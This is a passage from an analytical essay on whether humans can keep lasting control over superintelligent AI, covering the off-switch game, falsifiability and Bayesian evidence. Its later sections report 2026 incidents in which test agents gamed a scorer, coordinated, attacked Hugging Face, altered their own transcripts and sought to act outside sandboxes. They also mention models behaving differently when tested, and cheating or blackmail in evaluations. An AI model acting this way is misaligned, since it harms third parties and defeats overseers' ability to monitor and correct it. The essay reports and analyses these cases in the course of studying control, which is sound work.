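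The most encouraging example is the expert employee. A hospital's owners can't perform heart surgery, but they hire the surgeons and can dismiss the bad ones. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (the owner) has to give the agent (the surgeon) reasons to act in the principal's interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine might be easier to deal with in one way, because it has only the aims its makers give it, whereas an employee has interests of his own. The conflict with a machine comes from its makers' inability to specify the right behaviour for every situation. Contracts between people can't cover every situation either.

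But surgeons need their salaries, fear lawsuits and can lose their licences. They are also better than the owners only at surgery. An owner who doubts a surgeon's word can ask another surgeon, or hire a lawyer who knows more law than either of them. An ultra-intelligent machine would be better than all of these people at surgery, law and judging experts, and would be harder to punish. The example therefore depends on the agent being superior in only a few things and needing something from the principal, or from a society that supports the principal.

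Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that he doubted people could keep much more intelligent machines submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he suggested giving machines something like maternal instincts. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this.

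Hinton's comparison doesn't require the weaker party to have any power, which is an advantage if people will have very little. But it assumes that engineers can give a machine a concern for people as reliable as a good mother's concern for her child, and that the machine would pass this concern on to its successors. Maternal care evolved over millions of years and still fails in some families. A baby also has little control. It can wake its mother at night, but it can't correct her if she gives it the wrong medicine, and she decides what is good for it. Yampolskiy would call this delegated control, which he counts as a loss of control.

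The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, suggests that a superintelligence might revere humanity as its creator. He observes that most religions worship the creator of mankind without assuming anything in particular about the creator's intelligence. A superintelligence might therefore admire its makers even if it knew they were less intelligent. Wilks thinks this is at least as plausible as hostility.

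He may be right that reverence doesn't depend on a calculation of intelligence. But worshippers have usually believed their creator to be far more powerful than themselves, so religion offers few examples of reverence for a weaker maker. Believers also have to work out for themselves what their creator wants, and they have often disagreed about it, sometimes violently. A machine that revered humanity might likewise decide for itself what humanity wants and ignore what actual humans told it.

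In a 1960 paper, Norbert Wiener made the least encouraging comparison, between machines and slaves. He wrote that people want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help them, and also subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated the actions of less intelligent Roman masters. He offered no examples, though Roman writers complained that the emperor Claudius obeyed his former slaves.

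This comparison assumes that the more capable party has wishes that conflict with the master's, and that the master relies on his advice. Slaves obviously had such wishes, but Pinker and Russell disagree about whether machines will. The Roman case also only partly supports Wiener. A slave might decide how his master's money was invested and still be unable to leave, because the law and the army backed the master. The Romans crushed the great revolt led by Spartacus in 71 BC. Masters could therefore lose control of particular decisions but keep overall control through violence. But a slave was human, and at most a little cleverer than his master. An army gives much less assurance against a machine that is better at war than any general.

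### The off-switch game

In all of these comparisons, the stronger party already has its own character. Engineers can, at least in principle, choose a machine's goals, so they might design one that has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues looked for a way to change a machine's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, the best result was a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell's group later proposed a machine that tries to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is.

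Suppose that a household robot is thinking of cutting down an old apple tree. It believes that its owner would probably like more light in the garden. With probability 0.6, cutting the tree down is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.4 she loves the tree, and cutting it down is worth −10. The robot has three options:

- It can cut the tree down at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. This is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
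- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. If she always judges rightly, she lets it go ahead when the act is good (worth 10) and switches it off when the act is bad (worth 0). This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is the robot's best choice, even if it is neither timid nor obedient, because the owner's decision contains information the robot lacks and it loses nothing by waiting. If she switches it off, it has avoided an act that would have harmed her, and avoiding such harm is its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine never has a reason to disable the switch when the human is perfectly rational. It has a definite reason to keep the switch working as long as it thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

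The result depends on whether her decision is connected to what is good for her. If lightning struck the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have every reason to protect the switch from lightning.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. She lets a good act go ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

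0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting at once. If she errs four times in ten, both are worth 2. If she errs more often than that, a robot whose goal is to do what is best for her will stop asking.

The figure of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot is wrong about the tree. This follows from the payoffs. If the robot believes with probability *p* that the act is good, acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least one half, waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the robot is wrong. So in this example, the robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

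| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal and the result of its action gains nothing by waiting for a human's judgment, even if that judgment is perfect, and loses something if the human ever errs. This is a serious problem for lasting control, because an ultra-intelligent machine would presumably get better at working out what people want. Its reason to defer would shrink as it learned, unless people became more reliable at the same rate.

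Sometimes a machine ought not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on his own, and they say it would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch. The car already has the right goal, and the toddler doesn't understand driving. But an ultra-intelligent machine might surpass every adult by as much as the car surpasses the toddler. Even if the machine were right not to defer, people would have lost control of it.

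The robot could also be overconfident. Suppose it thinks it is 99% likely to be right about the tree when the true figure is 60%, and the owner errs one time in ten. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 8.9, so it cuts the tree down. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the paper, people err mostly when little is at stake. Under its formula, a person who errs 38% of the time when an act is worth +1 or −1 errs less than 1% of the time when it is worth +10 or −10. When the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve, its incentive to wait comes out as

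Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here σ² is the variance of the machine's estimate of what the act is worth, and μ is the average of that estimate. The letter *s* stands for how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an act as its value rises, and *c* for the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine waits if Δ is positive. Δ is larger when the machine is unsure of the act's value and the human judges well, and smaller when the machine strongly expects the act to be good or bad.

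The owner of an ultra-intelligent machine might be least able to judge its plans when the stakes are highest, although for many household decisions people probably judge best when the stakes are highest. A plan to redesign the world's banking system would matter far more than a plan for an apple tree, and the owner would be much less able to judge it.

Engineers can't solve the problem just by making the machine as unsure as possible about what its owner wants, because a machine with no idea can't choose anything sensible to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that adding more doubt than the evidence justified made the machine less useful, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A company competing to sell a more useful machine would be tempted to remove some of the doubt.

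In later versions of the off-switch game, the machine still accepts correction only under certain conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) again describes a balance between a machine too certain to accept correction from an irrational human and one too uncertain to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's preferences from a signal she sends. It never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even that may not be enough.

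The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the machine aims at what is good for the human. If training has given it some other aim, it learns nothing about that aim from her decision, and the proof no longer applies.

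### What would have to hold every time

The off-switch game is a clear counterexample to the claim that a more capable machine must always resist a less capable human. It doesn't show that anybody can build a machine that defers to humans, or that a machine that defers today will still defer once it has learned much more.

Pinker's argument depends on nobody building a machine with a dangerous goal and on people finding faults in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's depends on AI spreading slowly and on people who work with it doing more than signing off on what it does. These conditions may well hold for years, and people can do a lot to maintain them. But for humans to always keep control, the conditions would have to hold for every sufficiently powerful machine, including those that other machines design, and none of these writers gives a reason why they must.

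Russell's argument for the opposite view applies only to machines with fixed goals and enough influence to protect them, and he thinks engineers can build a different kind. He calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable".

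## Why is the claim of lasting control hard to test?

None of these arguments proves that humans will always keep control or that they will lose it. Waiting to see what happens is also a difficult way to settle the question, because of the logical form of the two claims and the nature of the event people would be waiting for.

### White swans and unicorns

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with two sentences. Nobody can conclusively verify "all swans are white", because the next swan may be black, but a single black swan would refute it. Finding one unicorn would verify "unicorns exist", but no search can refute it, because there may be a unicorn where nobody has looked.

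"Humans will always keep control" is like the sentence about swans. Each year of human control is consistent with the claim but can't prove it, while one loss of control would refute it. "Machines will some day take control" is like the sentence about unicorns. A takeover would verify it, but because it gives no date, no number of years without a takeover can refute it. Butler's 1863 prediction has this form, so it still can't be refuted. Good gave a date for the intelligence explosion, 1978, so his prediction could be tested, and it was wrong.

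Only one of the two claims is falsifiable, even though each is the other's negation. J. W. N. Watkins explains why in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), using the example of a mermaid. If a mermaid lives in a certain stretch of water and you can search all of it, you should expect to find her. If you can search only a tenth of it, chosen at random, your chance is one in ten. The chance shrinks as the water gets larger, and if the water has no boundary, the claim that a mermaid exists gives you no reason to expect to see one. The same is true of time. If a takeover will happen at a random moment in the next hundred years, there is a 10% chance that it will happen in the next ten. If "some day" means within the next ten thousand years, the chance is 0.1%.

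A time limit solves this problem. Watkins describes a man searching for a cure for a disease. If he fails, he can refute the claim that three years' hard research will produce a cure, but never the claim that a cure exists.

Popper's test favours the optimists only in a technical sense. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, and it is also false.

### "There must be some way to control it"

Defenders of human control often say that for every machine there is some way to control it. Watkins calls sentences of this form "all-and-some" statements. His main example is "Every substance is soluble in some solvent." A chemist who fails to dissolve a substance in a hundred liquids hasn't refuted this, because the next liquid may dissolve it. Similarly, if every known method of control failed on some machine, a defender could say that people hadn't yet found a method that works.

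Some all-and-some statements are easy to test. Watkins compares "Everybody has a soul-mate" with "Everybody has a mother". We know where to look for a mother, because an umbilical cord once joined her to her child. The claim about machines also becomes testable if its defenders name the method of control, for example by saying that operators can stop any machine within an hour by cutting the power to its data centres. Mongin (2008), in *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?*, questions the view that logical form determines whether a statement can be tested, and there are clear exceptions to it. For example, a single disobedient machine would refute "Every machine is obedient, and somebody somewhere can command it", even though that statement contains both an "every" and a "some".

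The claim of lasting control is as hard to refute as Butler's if only a permanent loss of control counts against it. It then means that people will always regain control some day. Even if machines had ruled for 300 years, a defender could still expect people to regain control eventually. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to say how long a loss must last before it counts, perhaps ten years.

Watkins compared doctrines that people can confirm but never refute to the claim that a house is haunted, which every rustle seems to support even though a quiet night doesn't refute it. In the same way, an optimist can count every working thermostat as evidence that humans will keep control, while a pessimist can count every rude chatbot as evidence that they won't. Watkins thought collecting such instances was nearly worthless. To test whether all swans are white, it is more useful to ask the keeper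 of a swannery whether he has ever seen one that wasn't than to ask how many white ones he has seen. The corresponding question about control is whether a capable machine has ever had both a reason and an opportunity to escape correction and, if so, what it did.

### A machine that doesn't exist yet

Nobody has built an ultra-intelligent machine, so all our observations are of weaker ones. These are evidence about the claim only if we have some theory of how behaviour changes as machines become more capable.

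People might not know when the real test of their control had begun. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists among the open questions whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. One formal measure, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores a system by how well it solves problems of different complexity. But this complexity is hard or impossible to calculate, and a system that is highly intelligent in one environment can be stupid in another.

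The test may also be impossible to repeat, because nobody could undo a permanent loss of control and try a better design. If the machines killed everybody, nobody would be left to record the result.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that leave no observers occur, because they base their estimates on the historical record and no one can find such a catastrophe in their own past. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe for this reason. If the argument applies to machines, anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or people were very lucky, so they can learn little about the risk from that record.

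Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this reasoning. He thinks it is tempting because it resembles a story about fishing. Sarah has a net with six-inch holes, so catching only big fish tells her almost nothing about how many small ones there are. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone can't determine what she should believe.

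Similarly, people who are alive today can treat their own existence as evidence, because they were more likely to get this far if the risk was low. A commenter under Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which discusses Thomas's paper, works through a small example. Suppose that the yearly risk of extinction is either 50% or 10%, and that both seem equally likely at first. After one year of survival, the probability that the risk is 50% falls to

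0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%

The calculation would be exactly the same if the danger were rain and the year had been dry.

Another commenter objected that the answer changes when there is more than one inhabited planet. With two planets, one standard rule for reasoning about which observer you might be gives about 39%. That is well below 50%, so survival still counts as evidence. Survival would stop being evidence only under a rule that compares people solely with others at the same stage of history, and the first commenter knew of nobody who had argued for such a rule.

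Thomas also considers events that are only sometimes fatal. He imagines a man who tosses a coin to find out how often it lands heads. The man's dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. In the same way, survivors can count near misses to estimate how often they happen, even though nobody could have survived to count a fatal event.

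Thomas seems to be right, but his conclusion is less useful for machines than for volcanoes. The rate of enormous eruptions hardly changes from one century to the next, whereas every new generation of machines may bring a different risk. The anthropic shadow also covers only losses of control that kill everybody. In Butler's scenario, humans would survive the loss of control and could record it.

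### Losses that nobody notices

Historical records might not show a loss of control. Suppose an AI system drafts a country's budget every year and ministers approve it. At first they change a tenth of the draft, but after twenty years they change almost nothing, because their changes have usually made things worse. Nobody could say in which year they lost control, and the official record would show ministers in charge throughout. A historian who counted these as years of human control would mistake evidence against the claim of lasting control for evidence that supports it.

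The ministers could test whether they still had control by overruling the system once a year, on a matter where a mistake would do little harm, and checking whether their decision took effect. They would also learn whether they could still draft a budget themselves.

A machine might also hide what it is doing, or behave differently when people test it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training had cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases, but that some of the drop might have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

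### Changing the definition afterwards

Even an obvious failure may not settle the argument if people can redefine the terms. Eden says this happened to "artificial intelligence". Textbooks defined the subject by the problems that seemed difficult but solvable at the time, such as playing chess well. Once computers could solve these problems, people stopped seeing those abilities as signs of intelligence. He argues that the unclear meaning makes the risks harder to assess, because nobody can say which abilities to expect or when.

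Both sides can explain away evidence against their claims. If a machine took over a country, an optimist could say that the people who programmed it were really in control. If an ultra-intelligent machine obeyed people for fifty years, a pessimist could say that it wasn't ultra-intelligent or was only biding its time. Lucas redefined "machine" in advance, when he said he would refuse to call an artificial mind one.

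### How much does a quiet year show?

An observation can favour a claim without proving it. Bayes's theorem gives the amount:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 99% chance of getting through any one year without losing control according to a "safer" hypothesis, and a 95% chance according to a "riskier" one. After ten such years, the likelihood ratio in favour of the safer hypothesis is

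(0.99 / 0.95)^10 ≈ 1.5

Someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely ends up with odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the safer one, so its probability rises from 50% to about 60%.

| Years without a loss of control | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the safer hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 50 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 100 | 62 | 98% |

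A loss of control is five times as probable in any year under the riskier hypothesis, so a single loss would cancel out the evidence from about 39 years without one.

The strict claim that humans will always keep control implies that there is no risk of losing it in any year. A rival hypothesis puts the risk at one in a thousand per year. If the two start out equally likely, a century without a loss would raise the probability of the strict claim only from 50% to about 52.5%. A century of observation would therefore be little help in distinguishing the two, even though the rival hypothesis implies that people will probably lose control within a thousand years.

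Quiet years are even weaker evidence if danger begins only when machines pass some threshold of ability. Suppose both hypotheses imply that people are certain to keep control until then. A quiet year before the threshold is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of lasting control stays at 50% however many such years pass. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that machines have already passed the threshold when a decade begins, and that otherwise they don't pass it during the decade. Ten quiet years would then raise the probability from 50% to only about 52%. This may be why optimists and pessimists can look at the same peaceful record and not change their minds.

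The optimist and the pessimist could learn more from experiments whose results they predict differently. Suppose researchers take a safeguard designed for one model and try it on a much stronger model. The optimist gives it an 80% chance of holding, and the pessimist gives it 40%. If it holds, the likelihood ratio is 2 in the optimist's favour, which is as much evidence as about seventeen quiet years in the first example. If it fails, the ratio is 3 in the pessimist's favour.

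### Are predictions of doom any easier to test?

Optimists complain that pessimists don't make predictions about the AI systems that will come before superintelligence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a post on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will develop preferences very different from human ones, and that once they are powerful enough, they will kill everybody as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues admit that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory can't be falsified in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

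Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate that critics will cite chatbots' friendliness as evidence against their view. They reply that this friendliness reveals little about the chatbots' motives, because their makers trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that anyone could reason the same way about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since she may be generous or may be planning to poison everybody.

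Friendly words from a machine are weak evidence that it is friendly, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, because a machine trained to sound friendly would very probably say them too. A coworker's offer of cookies is also weak evidence of good intentions. People eat the cookies because they already know that hardly any coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent machines, so comparing them to coworkers assumes from the start that they are unlikely to be hostile, which is what the two sides disagree about.

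Yudkowsky and Soares also list bad behaviour that they think supports their theory of alien drives, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues object that these are human vices, so they fit a theory of human drives better. This is a fair objection to the theory, but a machine with human vices wouldn't be easy to control either.

If a pessimist would treat scheming as evidence that a model is dangerous, the laws of probability require her to treat a fair search that finds none as at least some evidence that it is not. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, and a 20% chance that a search will catch it scheming. If catching it would raise her estimate of danger to 80%, then finding nothing must lower it to 42.5%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 50%. The same rule requires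 an optimist who treats clean results as evidence of safety to treat scheming as evidence of danger.

The deeper disagreement is about how many chances people will get to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI systems can kill everybody and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work "on the first try" in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems and correct them, much as developers made language models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If they are right, people will have plenty of evidence before the greatest danger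 arrives, but they will have very little if an intelligence explosion takes machines through that range in a few weeks. So the returns to self-improvement partly determine how testable both claims are.

Pessimists reply that people can often predict where a process will end without predicting how it will get there. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say exactly when it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. But physicists know the half-life from observing many other atoms. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth next year can also say where it will be next month, and people would be right to distrust one who couldn't. A pessimist who is very confident about the outcome should be able to make at least a few predictions about the machines that come first.

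The book's main claim is still falsifiable. Its title is a conditional statement, which people could refute by building a superintelligence with present methods and surviving. But if the book is right, this experiment would kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues' argument has a similar problem, since nobody can safely test whether repeated correction would still work on a machine strong enough to resist it.

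They also compare the book's method to theology. Watkins was more generous about claims that no observation can refute. He thought people could hold reasonable opinions about them, and that these opinions could be true or false but were less reliable than well-tested scientific theories. That seems a sensible attitude to both predictions.

### How to make the claims testable

People on either side can make their claims easier to test in three steps:

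1. Split the claim into the premises it needs.
2. For each premise, state what observation would count against it.
3. Fix the definitions, the dates and the judge before anyone sees the results.

The first step helps with a problem that the physicist Pierre Duhem raised in a passage Watkins quotes. When a prediction based on several assumptions fails, people learn that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Testing the premises separately leaves fewer assumptions to suspect each time.

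One argument from the human will, close to La Boétie's, is that machines will never dominate people because people can always refuse to obey. It needs at least three premises: that people have a will nothing can overcome, that they will use it to refuse when it matters, and that the machines will be unable to manage without them.

The first premise is untestable if its defenders say that anyone who gives in chose to do so. A testable version must be about what people do. Suppose researchers recruit 300 engineers by the end of 2028, all of whom understand that an AI system may be dangerous. Each engineer promises not to release the system from a sealed test network, then talks to the best available AI persuader for an hour a day for a week, with real money at stake. The defender predicts that fewer than 1% will release the system, and is wrong if ten do.

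Even if people usually refused to release a machine, it might get out by persuading just one of them. If 100 people each held a key and each had an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would give in is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If release required any five of them to agree, the chance would be less than one in 200. But this protection comes from the rule about keys, so the argument from will then depends on an institution.

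People can test the third premise, which is about dependence, by watching what machines need. Its defender might predict that before 2040 no large data centre will run for six months without human labour, including the labour that supplies its electricity and spare parts. If one did, workers could no longer count on a strike to stop the machines. None of these tests could disprove the belief that people keep an inner freedom even in chains, which isn't a belief about control.

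An argument from institutions is easier to divide into parts, because its defenders already talk about inspections and shutdowns. Suppose they claim that inspectors and emergency powers will keep AI systems under control. The limits in the following table are invented, and their exact values matter less than both sides agreeing on them beforehand.

| Premise | Result that would count against it |
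|---|---|
| Inspectors find dangerous faults in time | They miss more than 1% of the faults that testers secretly plant |
| Somebody orders a halt even when it is expensive | A system is still running three days after inspectors report a dangerous fault |
| The halt works | Any copy of the system is still running an hour after a surprise drill begins |
| All this remains true as machines improve | Results get worse over three successive generations of machines |

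The first test needs a large sample. Inspectors would have to find about 300 planted faults, without missing any, before anyone could be 95% confident that their true miss rate was below 1%. The testers can also plant only faults they have thought of, and a machine more intelligent than they are might have others.

Real events are better evidence about the second premise than drills are, because nobody in a drill loses a billion dollars by obeying. The incidents of 2026 have already provided some of this evidence.

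Nobody can finish testing the fourth premise, since a more capable machine may always follow. A defender of the claim can only repeat the first three tests on each new generation, while the machine is still too weak to make a failure permanent. The results would also have to stay good for machines that had learned what the inspectors look for.

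## What does the evidence so far show?

Nobody has run a planned series of such tests, but in the summer of 2026 AI companies encountered something like them by accident. There is also a record, going back to the 1960s, of things people said machines would never do. Critics often cite it against anyone who says machines will never escape human control.

### "Machines will never do that"

In 1965 the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had taken a few early successes as a sign that they would soon make gold. He argued that human thinking depends on abilities that computer programs lacked, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling what is essential from what isn't. He also pointed out that programs still couldn't play even amateur chess, though a program from MIT beat him at the game in 1967.

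People still tell this story as a warning against saying "never". Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and hadn't said what later ones couldn't do. His opponents also predicted badly. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used five well-known cases to try out a scheme for judging predictions. The cases were Dreyfus's criticism, Searle's Chinese room, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, Stephen Omohundro's paper on the drives that AI systems would develop, and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. Their post *AI prediction case study 2* classifies Dreyfus's criticism as a non-expert's, based on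 philosophical arguments and the "outside view", which means judging a case by what happened in similar ones (here, alchemy).

Anyone who argues that the next claim of "never" will fail because earlier ones did is also taking the outside view, which needs a fair sample of past claims. The failed claims aren't a fair sample, because events can refute a claim like "no machine will ever do this" but can never confirm it. Suppose people have made 100 such claims, and 70 of them are true. Eventually, 30 will have been refuted and 70 will still be open. Someone who counts only the settled claims will find that all of them were wrong.

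### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

The speed at which recent expectations have failed is more informative than the number that have failed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose players aren't told the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation designed it to measure the gap between AI and human learning, and found that people could solve every game. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, or 0.50% according to the April revision of the launch paper.

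The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
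|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Only the scores in the Standard column are comparable with one another. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

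Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a machine that solved the games would need more moves than people. That expectation held for less than six months. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

These results make it somewhat more likely that an ultra-intelligent machine is possible, which is the first premise of the argument for an intelligence explosion. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail unfamiliar tests. But ARC Prize points out that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Beating the median member of the public at unfamiliar games also falls far short of surpassing the cleverest person at everything.

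### What a failed "never" leaves open

The failed predictions about what machines could never do don't refute the claim that humans will always keep control, at least in its weaker forms. Yann LeCun expects people to be the boss of machines more intelligent than they are, so a machine that plays games, proves theorems or persuades people better than expected doesn't contradict him. The failed predictions do weaken the argument that humans *cannot* lose control because machines will always lack some ability.

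The claim that nobody will ever find a way to control a superintelligence is also open to doubt. It is a prediction about what engineers will never do, and such predictions have been wrong before.

Astra's behaviour shows that observing a system's ability is different from observing disobedience. In a separate set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs inside a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and saw no evidence that it tried to break out. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment in July, before Astra was available. But many of the July tasks were unsolvable, while Astra's games could be solved, and this seems to have mattered a great deal.

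Tests of ability affect control indirectly, because supervisors use them to decide how strong safeguards must be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how much Sol's result depended on its set-up. A supervisor who relied on the lower score would have underestimated the model. This problem could well get worse as models improve, since they may have more ability for a poor test to miss.

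### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of flaws the test's makers hadn't noticed, and most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given one of these tasks. They found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

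These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which both study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and disqualify cheats. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't built that check. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

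Nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face, so the incident is good evidence against the practical version of the argument from the maker's intention, the claim that people can rely on a machine to pursue only what they meant. Samuel could still say that nothing came out that people hadn't put in. The evidence should also apply to more capable machines trained in a similar way, because they can find more ways of earning a score that their makers never thought of.

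The incident also weakens the hope that machines will keep one another in check. OpenAI's agents began cooperating within hours, as Good had expected the first American and Russian machines to do. One became a coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. However, the agents ran on a few models from one company and were all trying to get the same thing from the scorer. Machines from rival developers, with conflicting aims, might behave differently.

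Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to alter the transcripts of their own actions and succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. This should be the most worrying finding for supervisors who rely on records. A more capable machine would presumably alter its records better, so the result probably understates how hard it will be for people to notice faults in later machines.

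Wijk and colleagues had so much material to investigate that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data didn't include all of the relevant activity. They also don't explain what in the models' training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, finding out would require outside researchers to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and perhaps remove parts of the training data to see what changed.

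### Does more capability mean less deference?

One comparison between generations of models is available. OpenAI reported in July that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but that a newer model, which could work towards an objective for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

This is evidence that deference may not last as machines improve. But it is one comparison at one company, and the persistence that made the model harder to contain also made it more useful. Engineers might be able to train a model that persists with its task and still stops at a boundary. In a brief on the incident, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN's scientific panel on AI explains why they can't expect this to happen by itself. Greater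 competence corrects mistakes that come from ignorance, but it can also make a system with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

An experiment that predates language-model agents illustrates the difference. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went skilfully to the old location, which more skill would only have helped it reach sooner.

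### Other incidents

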